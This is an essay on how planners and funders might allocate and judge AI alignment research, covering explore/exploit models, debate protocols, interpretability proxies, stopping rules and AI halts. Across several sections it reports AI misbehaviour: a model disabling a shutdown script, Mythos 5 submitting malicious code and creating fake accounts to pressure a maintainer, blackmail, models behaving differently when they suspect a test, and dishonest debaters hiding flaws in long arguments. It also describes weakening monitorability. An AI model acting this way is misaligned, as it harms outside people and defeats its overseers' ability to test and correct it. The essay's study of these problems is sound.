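The chance that A is valid rises from 41% to 43% between times 1.06 and 2.12, even though nobody works on A in that period. A has already failed for 1.06 units of time. If the problem is easy, that failure is strong evidence against A, which would have only a 26% chance of being valid. If the problem is hard, a valid approach could easily have taken longer, and A would have a 51% chance. When B fails too, a hard problem becomes more likely, so A's earlier failure is weaker evidence against A.

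B's failure slightly lowers the overall rate at which the researcher can expect success from A, from 0.518 to 0.516, because a hard problem also means slower progress. But the expected rate from a completely new approach drops by about 7%, from 1.05 to 0.98. The researcher returns to A because its prospects have hardly changed while those of the alternative have got worse.

The return lasts just 0.13 units of time here because the hard version is only twice as slow. If it were ten times as slow, with everything else unchanged, then by Wu's equations the researcher would drop A at about 1.7, drop B at about 3.5, and then work on both until inventing C at about 9. Planners in alignment may be unsure of the difficulty by far more than a factor of ten, as assumed in the calculations that spread difficulty over several orders of magnitude. On this model, they should be slow to rule out an approach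 after one disappointing programme.

Wu also shows when to stop inventing approaches. If the hard version is slow but solvable, the researcher should never stop. After long enough without success, they become convinced that all their approaches were flawed. Work on flawed approaches reveals nothing about the problem's difficulty, so their estimate of the difficulty drifts back to where it began. They were willing to start with that estimate, so they should be willing to try another approach. If the hard version is impossible, there is a maximum number of approaches worth inventing. So people who think alignment is very hard and people who think it may have no solution should behave differently, even if both expect the next few attempts to fail.

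### Paying people to explore

Wu then considers an entrepreneur who does the research and an investor who gets part of the reward. Both want success as early as possible, but the entrepreneur alone bears the cost of coming up with new approaches, and the investor cannot see what the entrepreneur is working on. Wu finds that an entrepreneur who receives only a share of the reward stays too long with each approach and tries too few.

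Suppose a solution is worth $100 million and a team has a 50% chance of finding it with its present approach. Adding a new approach would raise the chance to 65%, but would cost the team $6 million in unpaid time and lost publications. The extra chance is worth $15 million, so the team ought to add the new approach. But if the team receives only 30% of the solution's value, it gains $4.5 million, which is less than the cost, so it will keep to its present approach.

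| What the funder does | Chance of success | Funder's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the share at 30% | 50% | $35.0m |
| Raises the share to 40% | 65% | $39.0m |
| Keeps the share at 30% and pays $1.5m towards the new approach | 65% | $44.0m |

Raising the share works, but the funder gives up more of the reward from every approach, including the old one. Paying directly for the new approach is much cheaper. Wu's investor can't do this, but a research funder often can if its staff know enough to tell a new approach from a renamed old one.

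Most alignment researchers live on salaries and grants rather than a share of any returns, and they would gain mostly credit from success. The comparison still seems fair, because a researcher who leaves a familiar approach loses momentum and reputation immediately, while everyone benefits if the new one works. A funder can offset this by paying researchers for the months they spend learning a new area and not counting publications during that time.

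If everyone knows how difficult the problem is, Wu's investor should offer the largest share for early success, because an approach invented early keeps improving the odds afterwards. But if the difficulty is uncertain, an entrepreneur who has failed repeatedly may start to suspect that the problem is hard and need a larger share to keep exploring. In some of Wu's examples, the best share falls, rises and falls again over time. After a bad year, funders may therefore need to increase the budget for new ideas rather than cut it.

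*Exploit or Explore?*, an empirical study of how scientific labs allocate their resources, provides some evidence that exploration is useful. In its simulation, the labs would have published substantially less and received fewer citations if they had not explored. This result is simulated and measures papers, but it supports the general point that trying unfamiliar ideas helps people direct their later work.

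### Parallel trials or one approach revised

Wu's researcher gets better at judging an approach but never improves it. In practice, teams often change their method after a failure and try again. In *On Uncertainty, Ambiguity, and Complexity in Project Management*, Pich, Loch and De Meyer (2002) ask when a manager should rely on this kind of learning and when to run several independent attempts instead and keep the best.

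A manager needs neither if the team can list everything that might happen. One of their cases is a Southern California company that prepared land for housing. Its managers knew some of the soil might be damp and adjusted the plan as they dug. They could not prepare in the same way for prehistoric ruins or a rare animal, either of which could force them to redesign the whole operation.

When surprises of this kind are likely, Pich and colleagues recommend repeatedly revising a single approach if independent attempts are expensive or the work isn't urgent. If learning is slow or costly and the work is urgent, they recommend running several attempts at once. When both methods have diminishing returns, the manager can run a few attempts and let each team learn as it goes.

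Suppose a funder can pay for three team-years of work. A first attempt takes a year and has a 20% chance of success. If a team fails but understands why, its chance rises to 30% in the second year and 40% in the third.

| Plan | Success within 1 year | Within 2 years | Within 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent teams for one year | 49% | 49% | 49% |
| One team that learns from failure | 20% | 44% | 66% |
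| One team that learns nothing | 20% | 36% | 49% |

The team that learns is clearly the best choice if the funder can wait three years, but the three parallel teams are slightly better if the funder needs an answer within two. A team that learns nothing never does better than the parallel teams, although it may cost less because it can stop as soon as it succeeds.

Research on current models suits a single team because researchers can soon see whether a change has helped. When nobody can check a system's work, researchers learn much less from a failure, and they may not have many years. Both are reasons to support several attempts at once, provided they don't rest on the same assumption.

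Parallel teams need different incentives from a single team. No one can predict which attempt will win, so Pich and colleagues recommend rewarding every team for the overall success and having the teams share results along the way. They also recommend stopping an attempt once it clearly can't match another. Their advice on choosing between the methods is qualitative, and they say precise rules are unknown.

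### How debate was set aside and taken up again

Debate is a good test of Wu's model because researchers put much of the work aside and later returned to it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI systems debate each other to help people supervise work too complicated to judge directly.

A team at OpenAI then tested it on physics questions, with people playing the debaters. The dishonest debaters found many tricks, and the team changed the rules to block them. For instance, the team introduced a fixed structure of claims and objections when debaters evaded questions, and added a form of cross-examination when they exploited ambiguous words.

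One trick still worked, which Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update*, from around the end of 2020, calls the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can build a long argument that contains a mistake somewhere, without either debater knowing where. Suppose someone wants to deny that a very large number has any prime factors. They pick a value in the middle and claim that there are no factors below it and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false, but the calculation needed to find out which is far too long.

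The dishonest debater can repeat the manoeuvre. If each claim splits into two, ten rounds produce 1,024 claims, and perhaps only one is false. A judge who checks one at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding it. An honest argument can be just as long, and the judge may be unable to tell the two apart. Barnes and Christiano doubted that the example about factors would cause trouble in practice, since a judge might notice that the question was suspiciously hard. But they could construct arguments like it for all the physics questions they were studying, and those were much harder to spot.

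They had no fix, and called their earlier hope for debate "overly optimistic". They were becoming more interested in "learning the prior", an idea for supervising what a model has learned from patterns in data, which debate handles badly. They also thought that theory or machine learning experiments would now teach them more than further debates between people. They did not say that they were abandoning debate. The following April, Barnes discussed the work on the podcast AXRP (2021), including how learning the prior could augment debate.

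By November 2023, another group had taken up debate. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes work based on the 2018 proposal and a more recent agenda from Anthropic and New York University. Researchers could now use language models as debaters. A 2023 attempt to train models to debate did not make judges significantly more accurate, but *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported an improvement.

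The theory also changed when Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed a debate in which one AI writes out all its steps, the other points to one it thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The honest side needs little more computing than it takes to solve the problem, however much the dishonest side uses. This works if people can judge every step. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, from June 2024, explains that there may be far too many steps to write out if each has to be simple enough for a person to follow, and that breaking the problem into larger pieces brings the old difficulty back.

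In May 2025 the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which outlines the argument a developer would have to make to rely on debate. The paper lists a solution to obfuscated arguments among the parts still missing, and UK AISI made supplying those parts one of its research agendas.

A protocol aimed at the gap followed a month later, and UK AISI presents it as a response to the obfuscated arguments problem. One AI divides a claim into smaller ones, and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. The first can win only by showing that an estimate is wrong, which it cannot do reliably if it doesn't know where its own mistake is. However, honest arguments can win only if small errors in the estimates don't change the conclusion. An argument that needs all of its 100 independent steps fails this condition,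 because lowering the probability of each step from 100% to 99% lowers the probability of the conclusion to 37%. Nobody knows how many important questions have arguments that meet the condition.

Results since then have been mixed. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou) ran the first end-to-end test of the new protocol with trained models and found problems with the incentives, even though the rewards matched the theory. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, June 2026) found that debate helps a weaker AI judge only above a certain level of ability. Researchers who tested only judges below that level could have concluded that debate doesn't work at all.

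Some of the new work follows Steinhardt's advice. Training a model to debate takes a lot of compute, so *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* describes a lighter trial for screening sets of rules before a full training run. In the trial, a model writes several answers and the researchers keep the one that scores best. They found that longer debates made the judge harder to fool in settings where fooling it was a problem. Improving both sides together, which is supposed to be the point of debate, did no better than improving one side against a fixed critic.

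Debate therefore fits Wu's pattern of leaving an approach and returning to it, but the reasons seem to differ. In the model, researchers return because failures elsewhere make it more likely that the problem is hard. The published reasons for returning to debate are mostly that debate itself changed after researchers left it, because the theory improved and models became capable enough to take part. Planners should expect such changes in AI, where the tools improve every few months, so they should re-examine dropped approaches when new models arrive as well as when current projects fail.

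The OpenAI team also stopped in a way that made the work easier to restart. Barnes and Christiano published the exact obstacle, with examples, so others could work on it years later. It also helped that Irving, the first author of the 2018 proposal, stayed interested, co-wrote the later theory and became chief scientist at the UK institute. Irving has since helped launch Resolution, an organisation with a portfolio of safety projects. Paying one person to maintain a dropped approach and write down what stopped it costs very little compared with rediscovering the approach.

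### Where alignment departs from the model

Wu's researcher recognises success immediately and stops. Alignment researchers may not recognise it, and they could also stop too early. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Google DeepMind's alignment team trained a model on mathematics problems by rewarding answers that an AI judge rated highly. The judge's scores kept rising, but the share of correct answers soon peaked and then fell. Training with debate reduced the problem. The team could see both results only because it had the correct answers, and most of the work that alignment researchers worry about has no answer key.

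In the main model, the approaches also look equally promising at the start. Wu argues that the results largely hold when some look better than others. In that case, the researcher should begin with the approach most likely to be valid, and may later return to old approaches even when the difficulty is known, because the remaining new ones are less promising. This version seems closer to alignment research, where researchers have opinions about which approaches are promising.

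More importantly, Wu treats the validity of each approach as independent of the others. If A and B rest on the same assumption, B's failure is also evidence against A. In the worked example, B's failure raised the chance that A was valid by only two percentage points, so a modest overlap could make that chance fall instead. Before going back to an old approach, a planner should ask whether the newer one failed for a reason that also applies to the old one. The case for returning is strongest when the two have little in common.

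Wu's researcher has no deadline either, only a preference for earlier success. Suppose that at time 2.12 in the example, everything has to be finished soon. A new approach offers faster progress than A or B but costs 0.1 to invent. Ignoring the preference for earlier success, inventing it isn't worthwhile if less than about 0.3 units of time remain, which is under a third of the time A first received. Other economists whom Wu cites have found that a deadline alone can make people return to their original idea.

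The deadline for alignment research is roughly when AI systems arrive that people cannot check, and planners disagree by many years about when that will be. Someone who expects such systems in two years has little reason to start a new approach that needs three years to produce results. They should fund old approaches that can still make progress in the time left, especially those that failed because they lacked better models or computing power. Someone who expects to have fifteen years should still pay people to invent new approaches.

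## Judging progress without knowing what the solution looks like

After a year or two, a funder will want to know how the research it backs is going. A planner with a cost curve can report, for example, that 60 of the 100 units of harm are gone. Nobody can give a comparable figure for alignment, because nobody knows what the finished work would be.

Project milestones don't solve this problem. If a team promises two papers and a trained model by June and delivers them all, the funder learns mainly that the team is reliable, and little about how much work remains. Milestones are more informative for bridge builders, who have a drawing of the whole bridge and know how much is left once the piers are up.

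Alignment programmes therefore rely on proxies that people can measure now in place of the outcome that matters. The usual ones are scores on behaviour tests, success on tasks with known answers, reductions of the problem to smaller ones, and arguments that a system is safe. Any of these can improve without bringing the outcome closer.

### Behaviour tests and known answers

A falling misbehaviour score shows that a model behaves better in situations like those in the test. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* describes the properties that such tests measure as "relatively surface-level". It says such tests are enough for chatbots, but not for systems that will face high-stakes situations nobody has anticipated.

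A model with a perfect test score may still misbehave often in use. Suppose a model misbehaves in none of 1,000 test runs. If its true rate of misbehavior were 0.3%, it would pass all 1,000 about 5% of the time, so the test barely rules out a rate that high. At that rate, a model that does a million tasks a day would misbehave about 3,000 times a day. These estimates assume that the real tasks resemble the tests.

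Researchers can study supervision that is too weak for the job by using tasks with known answers. In one experiment that Anthropic's researchers cite, GPT-2 supervised the training of the far more capable GPT-4, and the experimenters scored the result against correct answers they had held back. Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% of the questions right, and the strong model would get 90% right if trained on correct answers. If the strong model gets 75% right after training under the weak supervisor, the method has closed half the gap.

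That would show that a model can outdo its teacher on these questions, but not that it would do so when the teachers are people and nobody has the answers. Anthropic's researchers compare the danger to a student who learns to write what a less intelligent teacher will mark as correct. A very capable model may understand human mistakes well enough to do this, while GPT-2's mistakes may be easier to ignore.

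Researchers can also test their methods on a problem whose answer was planted. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes an exercise in which one team trained a model to have a hidden goal and other researchers, who did not know the goal, tried to find it. Success shows that their methods can find a planted goal. Whatever arises by accident during training might be harder to find, and it might not be a single, clear goal.

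### Smaller problems and safety arguments

Researchers sometimes make progress by replacing a vague problem with one they can state exactly. Anthropic's researchers do this for supervision. Developers train a model with a score R, which differs systematically from a true score R\* that nobody has access to. A model that can predict the difference can exploit it. The narrower problem is to use the model's help to build a new score R′ that is closer to R\*. Researchers can work on this today by taking a task where they know R\*, deliberately adding errors to that score, and measuring how much of the error a method removes.

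Splitting a problem into smaller ones lets people tell when they have solved each piece. But solving a piece is progress on the whole problem only if someone has shown that solving all the pieces would solve it. A planner who hears that nine of ten pieces are finished should ask how anyone knows there are ten, and whether most of the difficulty is in the last one. The list can also grow because the research is going well. The OpenAI team that tested debate found the obfuscated arguments problem only after fixing several easier ones, so it finished with a harder open problem and a much better understanding of debate.

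A safety argument is a case that a particular system will not cause a disaster. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has eight main claims about misalignment. One is that a model is very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere. Another is that safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists. Suppose we put the chance of such misalignment at 5%, and the chance that the safeguards would work if it exists at 60%. The chance that the misalignment exists and the safeguards fail is then 5% × 40%, or 2%.

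With a better argument of this kind, people can see which beliefs they are relying on and where the evidence is thin. The argument cannot show that the list of dangers is complete, so Anthropic has to include "Threat modeling is sufficient" as a separate claim. Part of the support for the first claim also comes from Anthropic's assessment of how its models behave. That support would be weaker if the models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, a possibility it lists among the limitations.

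### The case for proxy tasks

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind, led by Neel Nanda, used to aim at reverse-engineering models completely. It changed its strategy partly because more capable models had made it possible to study new questions experimentally, and partly because it was disappointed with its progress towards the old goal. The team also thinks a poor proxy had slowed its work. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into simple features, and judged them mainly by how accurately a small number of features could reproduce the original activity. The error fell, but nobody could say how useful a smaller error was or how small it had to be.

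The team learned much more when it tried to use the features. It had predicted that a classifier built on them would hold up better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The features also did poorly at making a model forget things, though they were good at turning up facts nobody was looking for, such as a hidden goal. The team cut back its work on them, and doubts it could have made that decision confidently by watching the error fall.

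*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends that each project have a "North Star", a stepping stone towards safe advanced AI, and a proxy task that tracks it. The main test of a proxy task is whether success would convince the researchers that they had got closer to the North Star. For example, the North Star might be to stop future models from acting differently when tested, and the proxy task might be to stop a current model from doing so. On that task, the best method used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's internal activity. Sparse autoencoders, which researchers had spent years developing, did no better.

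A proxy task can also test researchers' understanding of a model, if they use their explanation to predict its behaviour. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished some mathematics problems. Researchers read the model's reasoning and guessed that conflicting instructions had confused it. If so, telling it clearly that shutdown took priority should end the behaviour, and with that instruction it always complied. Researchers who only counted disabled scripts might have concluded that the model was trying to preserve itself.

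Nanda's team accepts that researchers can optimize too hard for a proxy. A lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now" would score very well on a test full of such admissions but miss any real deception. The team therefore wants researchers to keep asking how their proxy could fail to measure what they care about, and to replace it when it does fail.

### The case for complete understanding

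Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, worries that this approach favours fixes nobody understands. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) compares finding such fixes to changing settings in broken software until it happens to work. Such a fix may fail at any time, and advanced AI will probably be very different from present models. Researchers who know why a method works are more likely to know which changes will break it.

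Gao would judge progress by how strict a measure researchers can meet. One of the tests he favours is to find the small part of a network that supposedly produces some behaviour, disable everything else, and see whether the behaviour survives. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest such measures, so researchers use weaker ones.

He also points out that explanations now need far fewer parts. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, or over 1,500 channels in all. His team has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison is not entirely fair, because his team trained new models designed to be easier to understand.

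Critics doubt that complete understanding is possible. One reader of Gao's essay argued that an AI contains too much detail about the world for any person to take in, and that answering even one question with certainty requires ruling out hidden structure everywhere else. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* similarly questions whether a terabyte-sized model can be explained briefly enough for people to grasp. Nanda once aimed for complete understanding but, according to the podcaster Wiblin, now thinks the strongest form of that ambition is probably dead.

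Another reader defended Gao by arguing that if developers keep selecting models that look good to some detector, they may end up with models whose faults it can't detect. Understanding the cause of a fault might let them correct it without this selection pressure. *the pragmatic interpretability trap* adds that a field can't easily keep two measures of progress, because the one with quick results tends to displace the other.

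The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Nanda's team calls complete reverse-engineering one bet among several and does not want it to stop. Gao has the better argument about very capable systems, since success on a current model does not show whether the method works for a reason that will still hold in those systems. But a funder can't use a measure to choose between projects if they all score zero on it. The funder could support both kinds of work and ask each group for predictions that others can check. For example, Gao expects a full explanation of a small model to make the next larger one easier to explain. It would count heavily against his plan if each larger model took as much work as starting from scratch.

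### Models that suspect a test

Claude Sonnet 4.5, Nanda's example of a model with a misleading score, is more than a year old, and newer models suspect tests more often. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic used an investigator with interpretability tools to examine each transcript from an automated audit. A judge model then scored how strongly the internal evidence linked awareness of a test to the model's choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts met the standard for such a link. The figures were 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

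The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports a much higher figure, using a looser standard. A pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The two figures do not conflict, because considering the possibility is different from acting on it.

Suspicion can distort a misbehaviour score in either direction, as three invented models show.

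| Model | Suspects a test | Misbehaves when suspicious | Misbehaves otherwise | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% of runs | 0% | 10% | 7.0% |
| B | 80% of runs | 0% | 10% | 2.0% |
| C | 80% of runs | 10% | 1% | 8.2% |

B looks much safer than A only because it is better at detecting tests. The two behave identically whenever they classify a situation as real.

Mythos 5.2 raises this question in practice. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that the model is less likely than before to break out of the closed environments where developers test models.

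An invented example shows how much suspicion it would take to produce such a fall by itself. Suppose an old model breaks out in 40% of scenarios and never suspects a test. A new model breaks out in only 4%, but is just as likely to break out as the old one when it doesn't suspect a test. The new model would then have to suspect a test, and behave perfectly as a result, in 90% of scenarios. If it did so in 43%, the rate would fall only to 23%, and something else, such as better training, would have to explain the rest. If it did so in 96%, suspicion could explain the whole fall. The 43% and 96% are awareness figures for Mythos 5.2 from other tests, so they can't show what caused the fall here, but they show how much the answer depends on a quantity that nobody has published. The blogger cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much test awareness changes the model's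 behaviour, or even in which direction.

The direction of the effect is uncertain, because a model may also behave worse when it thinks nothing is real. In July 2026, AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI (2026) reports that in the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted.

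In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The paper therefore recommends counting bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model believes it is in a simulation.

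Model C in the table looks like the worst of the three, although it is the safest when it thinks a situation is real. That safety doesn't help if it mistakes a real situation for a test, and evaluators can also cause this mistake. In four other cases that Anthropic examined in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet.

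Newer models have behaved better in such tests, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training or test awareness explains the improvement. Suppressing test awareness and testing again, as Anthropic's team did with Sonnet 4.5, may not settle this. Several interventions stopped that model from mentioning tests but did not bring out the blackmail that another intervention revealed, so a model that no longer mentions tests may still suspect it is being tested.

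Watching models in actual use would avoid some of these problems, but it is also getting harder. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than they expected.

### When a bad result changes a decision

Flawed tests can still be useful. When Mythos 5 attacked real targets, AISI's cyber tests gave models internet access as standard practice. Anthropic reports that this is no longer standard.

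A failed test is usually more informative than a passed one. Suppose a planner thinks a new model is as likely to be unsafe as safe. Unsafe models often hide their faults, so they fail the test only 40% of the time, and safe models fail it 2% of the time by accident. A failure then raises the chance that the model is unsafe from 50% to 95%, while a pass lowers it only to 38%. A planner can reasonably stop a release because the model failed such a test, but should want evidence beyond a pass before approving one.

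A pass is even weaker evidence of safety when a company has made repeated attempts. If a company made three unsafe versions and each had an independent 60% chance of passing, there would be a 94% chance that at least one passed. When a company shelves a model that failed and later releases a version that passed, outsiders need to know what the company changed and whether it used new tests in order to judge how much the pass means.

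Incidents can also change a developer's judgement of risk. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. It released the models anyway. A planner can avoid arguing about whether such a decision was right by deciding beforehand what each rating will lead to.

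### Stopping rules

A research team should write down, before it starts, which result would make it stop. Otherwise it can attribute almost any poor result to a weak model, too little data or a badly chosen test. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's assessment of biological risks. He agrees that the model did not cross the threshold, but wants to know what kind of higher number would have crossed it.

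Nanda's team sets a time limit on exploratory work, ideally two weeks, and looks for a task that would show whether the idea is useful. If researchers can't find one, they may extend the limit once and then should stop, preferably after talking to someone outside the project. Two weeks is too short for a new theory, and critics of the team's strategy doubt that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance what their theories would be useful for. A funder can allow three years for such work and still ask for a result by a set date, such as an explanation that correctly predicts the outcome of an experiment nobody has run. Researchers who stop a project should stay open to returning to the idea, because the obstacle may later disappear.

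The planner should also keep some tests hidden from the researchers. If a team tries 20 useless variations of a method, and each has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. A hidden test can catch a variation that passed by luck. The team shouldn't learn its score on the hidden test after every attempt, because it would gradually fit the method to that test.

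Outsiders are the natural choice to keep such tests, but their independence depends on the agreement they sign. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, assessed how well Mythos 5.2 could do AI research. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR disclosed this, so readers can allow for it. A funder paying for hidden tests should insist that the testers may publish without the developer's approval, with only genuine secrets removed.

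Lastly, the method should work in a new setting that somebody else chooses. This requirement should help detect the pattern Kutasov and colleagues found, where training on examples similar to the test improved only the test score.

| Tests the team can see | Hidden tests | New setting | What the planner should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | No change | No change | Stop, or change the method |
| Better | Better | No change | Use it in familiar settings and study why it fails elsewhere |
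| Better | Better | Better | Pay outsiders to repeat the work |

These rules resemble the signposts that planners use for whole strategies, but they apply to one project and somebody has to enforce them, preferably not the team's own leader. A model that recognises hidden tests can also defeat them, so the planner should ask for separate results for runs in which the model seemed to suspect a test and runs in which it didn't.

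### Recognising a lever

If a project passes all this, the planner still has to decide whether it has found a lever or just a good technique. A lever should have a graded effect that people can forecast. Suppose one dose of some treatment leaves a 20% misbehaviour rate, two doses leave 14% and four leave about 10%. Each doubling removes roughly 30% of the remaining misbehaviour, so eight doses should leave about 7%. If the team records that forecast before testing eight doses and then measures 7%, the treatment has a predictable graded effect, which present training methods lack.

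The team should also know what caused the improvement and have ruled out other explanations. One obvious alternative is that the model behaves better because it suspects a test, so the improvement should be about as large when it does not suspect one. Work like Gao's could be most useful here to people who care only about results, because it might show what the treatment changed inside the model.

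Finally, outsiders should be able to reproduce the effect on another company's models, with tests they wrote themselves. Some of them should be people who expected the method to fail, which is why Sarewitz and Nelson's demand for clear criteria matters here. The outsiders can also hide the correct answers from the supervisors, to imitate work that people can't check. This would still be indirect evidence about systems far beyond human ability, but much better than a low score on one test.

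None of these criteria depends on what the method is, so a planner could apply them to an approach that nobody has thought of yet. However, requiring a graded effect might wrongly exclude a proof that an AI built in a certain way will always accept correction, because a proof can't be applied in larger or smaller amounts. Given such a proof, the planner should ask outsiders to check it, especially its assumptions, and pay them to look for a system that satisfies the assumptions but still resists correction.

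## Buying time and automating the search

If no approach passes these tests, a planner who doesn't know what a solution looks like can still give the search more time by delaying the arrival of systems whose work nobody can check. The planner can also speed up the search, perhaps by having AI systems do much of the work.

### Time and money

Suppose research has a 5% chance of finding a solution each year, and very capable systems will arrive in five years. The chance of finding a solution in time is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. The planner could try to double the time, or spend more in the hope of doubling the yearly chance.

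| Plan | Chance of success if a solution is reachable | Chance if there is a 50% chance that none is |
|---|---|---|
| Five years at 5% a year | 23% | 11% |
| Ten years at 5% a year | 40% | 20% |
| Five years at 10% a year | 41% | 20% |

Doubt about whether a solution exists halves the value of both extra time and extra money. The two are equally valuable here only if the money doubles the yearly chance of success. Returns to research are often roughly logarithmic, so doubling the budget may raise that chance by much less. If the chance rose only from 5% to 6%, five years of work would give a 27% chance of success, and the planner should prefer the extra time.

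Some work also has to happen in order. Suppose a theory needs three steps of two years each, and nobody can start a step before seeing the result of the previous one. More money can't get the theory finished in five years, but ten years could be enough even on a modest budget.

Extra time can also be the worse option. Researchers learn from new models, and a halt would leave them with the old ones. If that cut the yearly chance to 2% during the five extra years, the ten-year figure would drop from 40% to 30%. A halt may also collapse early. If the yearly chance stayed the same but the halt had a one-in-five chance of collapsing at the start of each extra year, the ten-year figure would be 32%.

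Unlike research funding, a halt postpones the danger even if researchers learn nothing, and this is the most important difference between them. The value of the delay depends on how the halt ends. Even if a solution is reachable, there is a 60% chance that nobody finds it within ten years. If the halt ends on a fixed date, developers will then build the systems even if nobody has found a solution. If it ends only when someone has a solution, developers won't build the systems without one, but the halt will last forever if no solution exists.

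### MIRI's off switch

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants a halt that lasts until people know how to build powerful AI safely. MIRI's *Summary* of its governance research, current as of April 2026, considers four options. The United States could race to build superintelligence first, governments could leave companies mostly alone, countries could threaten to sabotage one another's projects, or they could agree on a way to stop. MIRI thinks the first two would probably end with systems nobody can steer. Sabotage could lead to war, and countries might still build dangerous systems for economic reasons.

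MIRI wants governments to start building an "off switch" for AI before they agree that a halt is necessary, because building it could take years. The switch would consist of the technical, legal and institutional arrangements needed to shut down dangerous AI projects and to verify that nobody is running one. Governments might want these arrangements anyway, to deal with terrorists who use AI.

Governments could first use the switch for a short pause, perhaps after an AI disaster convinced them of the danger. MIRI warns that such a disaster may not happen before it is too late, so governments might decide to act sooner. The pause would give them time to arrange a lasting, global moratorium. Narrow AI systems could continue to work on biology and medicine while people learned enough about AI to solve the safety problems. The *Summary* does not specify what research would achieve this, though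 Carlsmith reports that MIRI's leaders hope for researchers with biologically enhanced abilities.

A halt meets the definition of a lever better than any alignment method does. A system that nobody builds cannot harm anyone, a longer or wider halt prevents more exposure, and inspectors can count computer chips. But a halt reduces only exposure to the danger, so a system built by the old methods after it ends would be as dangerous as before.

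### Enforcement, rivals and lost benefits

In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI's leaders Altman, Brockman and Sutskever objected to stopping the development of superintelligence. They wrote that stopping it would require "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might not work. They added that superintelligence costs less to build every year while the number of developers grows.

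MIRI's answer is to monitor the advanced chips needed to train AI, which is promising because the supply chain is currently fragile. MIRI concedes that monitoring would become much less promising if the supply chain expanded first. It also wants to restrict the publication of methods that would let developers use far fewer chips, and to steer key researchers towards safer work. These measures come closer to the surveillance that OpenAI's leaders described, since ideas are much harder to track than chips. A halt is therefore probably easier to enforce now than it will be later, which is a good argument for building the off switch early.

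The second objection concerns rivals. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei, who runs Anthropic, does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, and believes companies can build it safely. MIRI replies that the winner of such a race would not keep the advantage, because the AI systems would end up with the power.

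Suppose a careful developer's system has a 10% chance of causing a disaster and a reckless rival's has a 30% chance. If the careful developer stops alone, the world may be worse off. If the figures are 80% and 90%, it hardly matters who wins, and both countries have a strong reason to stop together. So the objection is strongest against stopping alone, and it weakens as alignment gets harder. Amodei accepts part of this argument, writing that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

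The third objection is that people would die during a delay whom advanced AI could have saved. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths, a one-year delay would lead to roughly 30 million more deaths, or about 0.36% of everyone alive. The delay would save lives overall only if it lowered the chance that AI kills everyone by more than about 0.36 percentage points.

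In the example above, a sixth year of research adds 3.9 points to the chance of a solution. If a solution would cut the risk of extinction from 20% to 10%, the extra year lowers that risk by 0.39 points, which roughly offsets the harm of the delay. If a solution would cut the risk from 50% to 10%, the benefit is about four times the harm. But if there is only a 50% chance that a solution is reachable, both benefits halve, and the extra year is worth the delay only in the second case.

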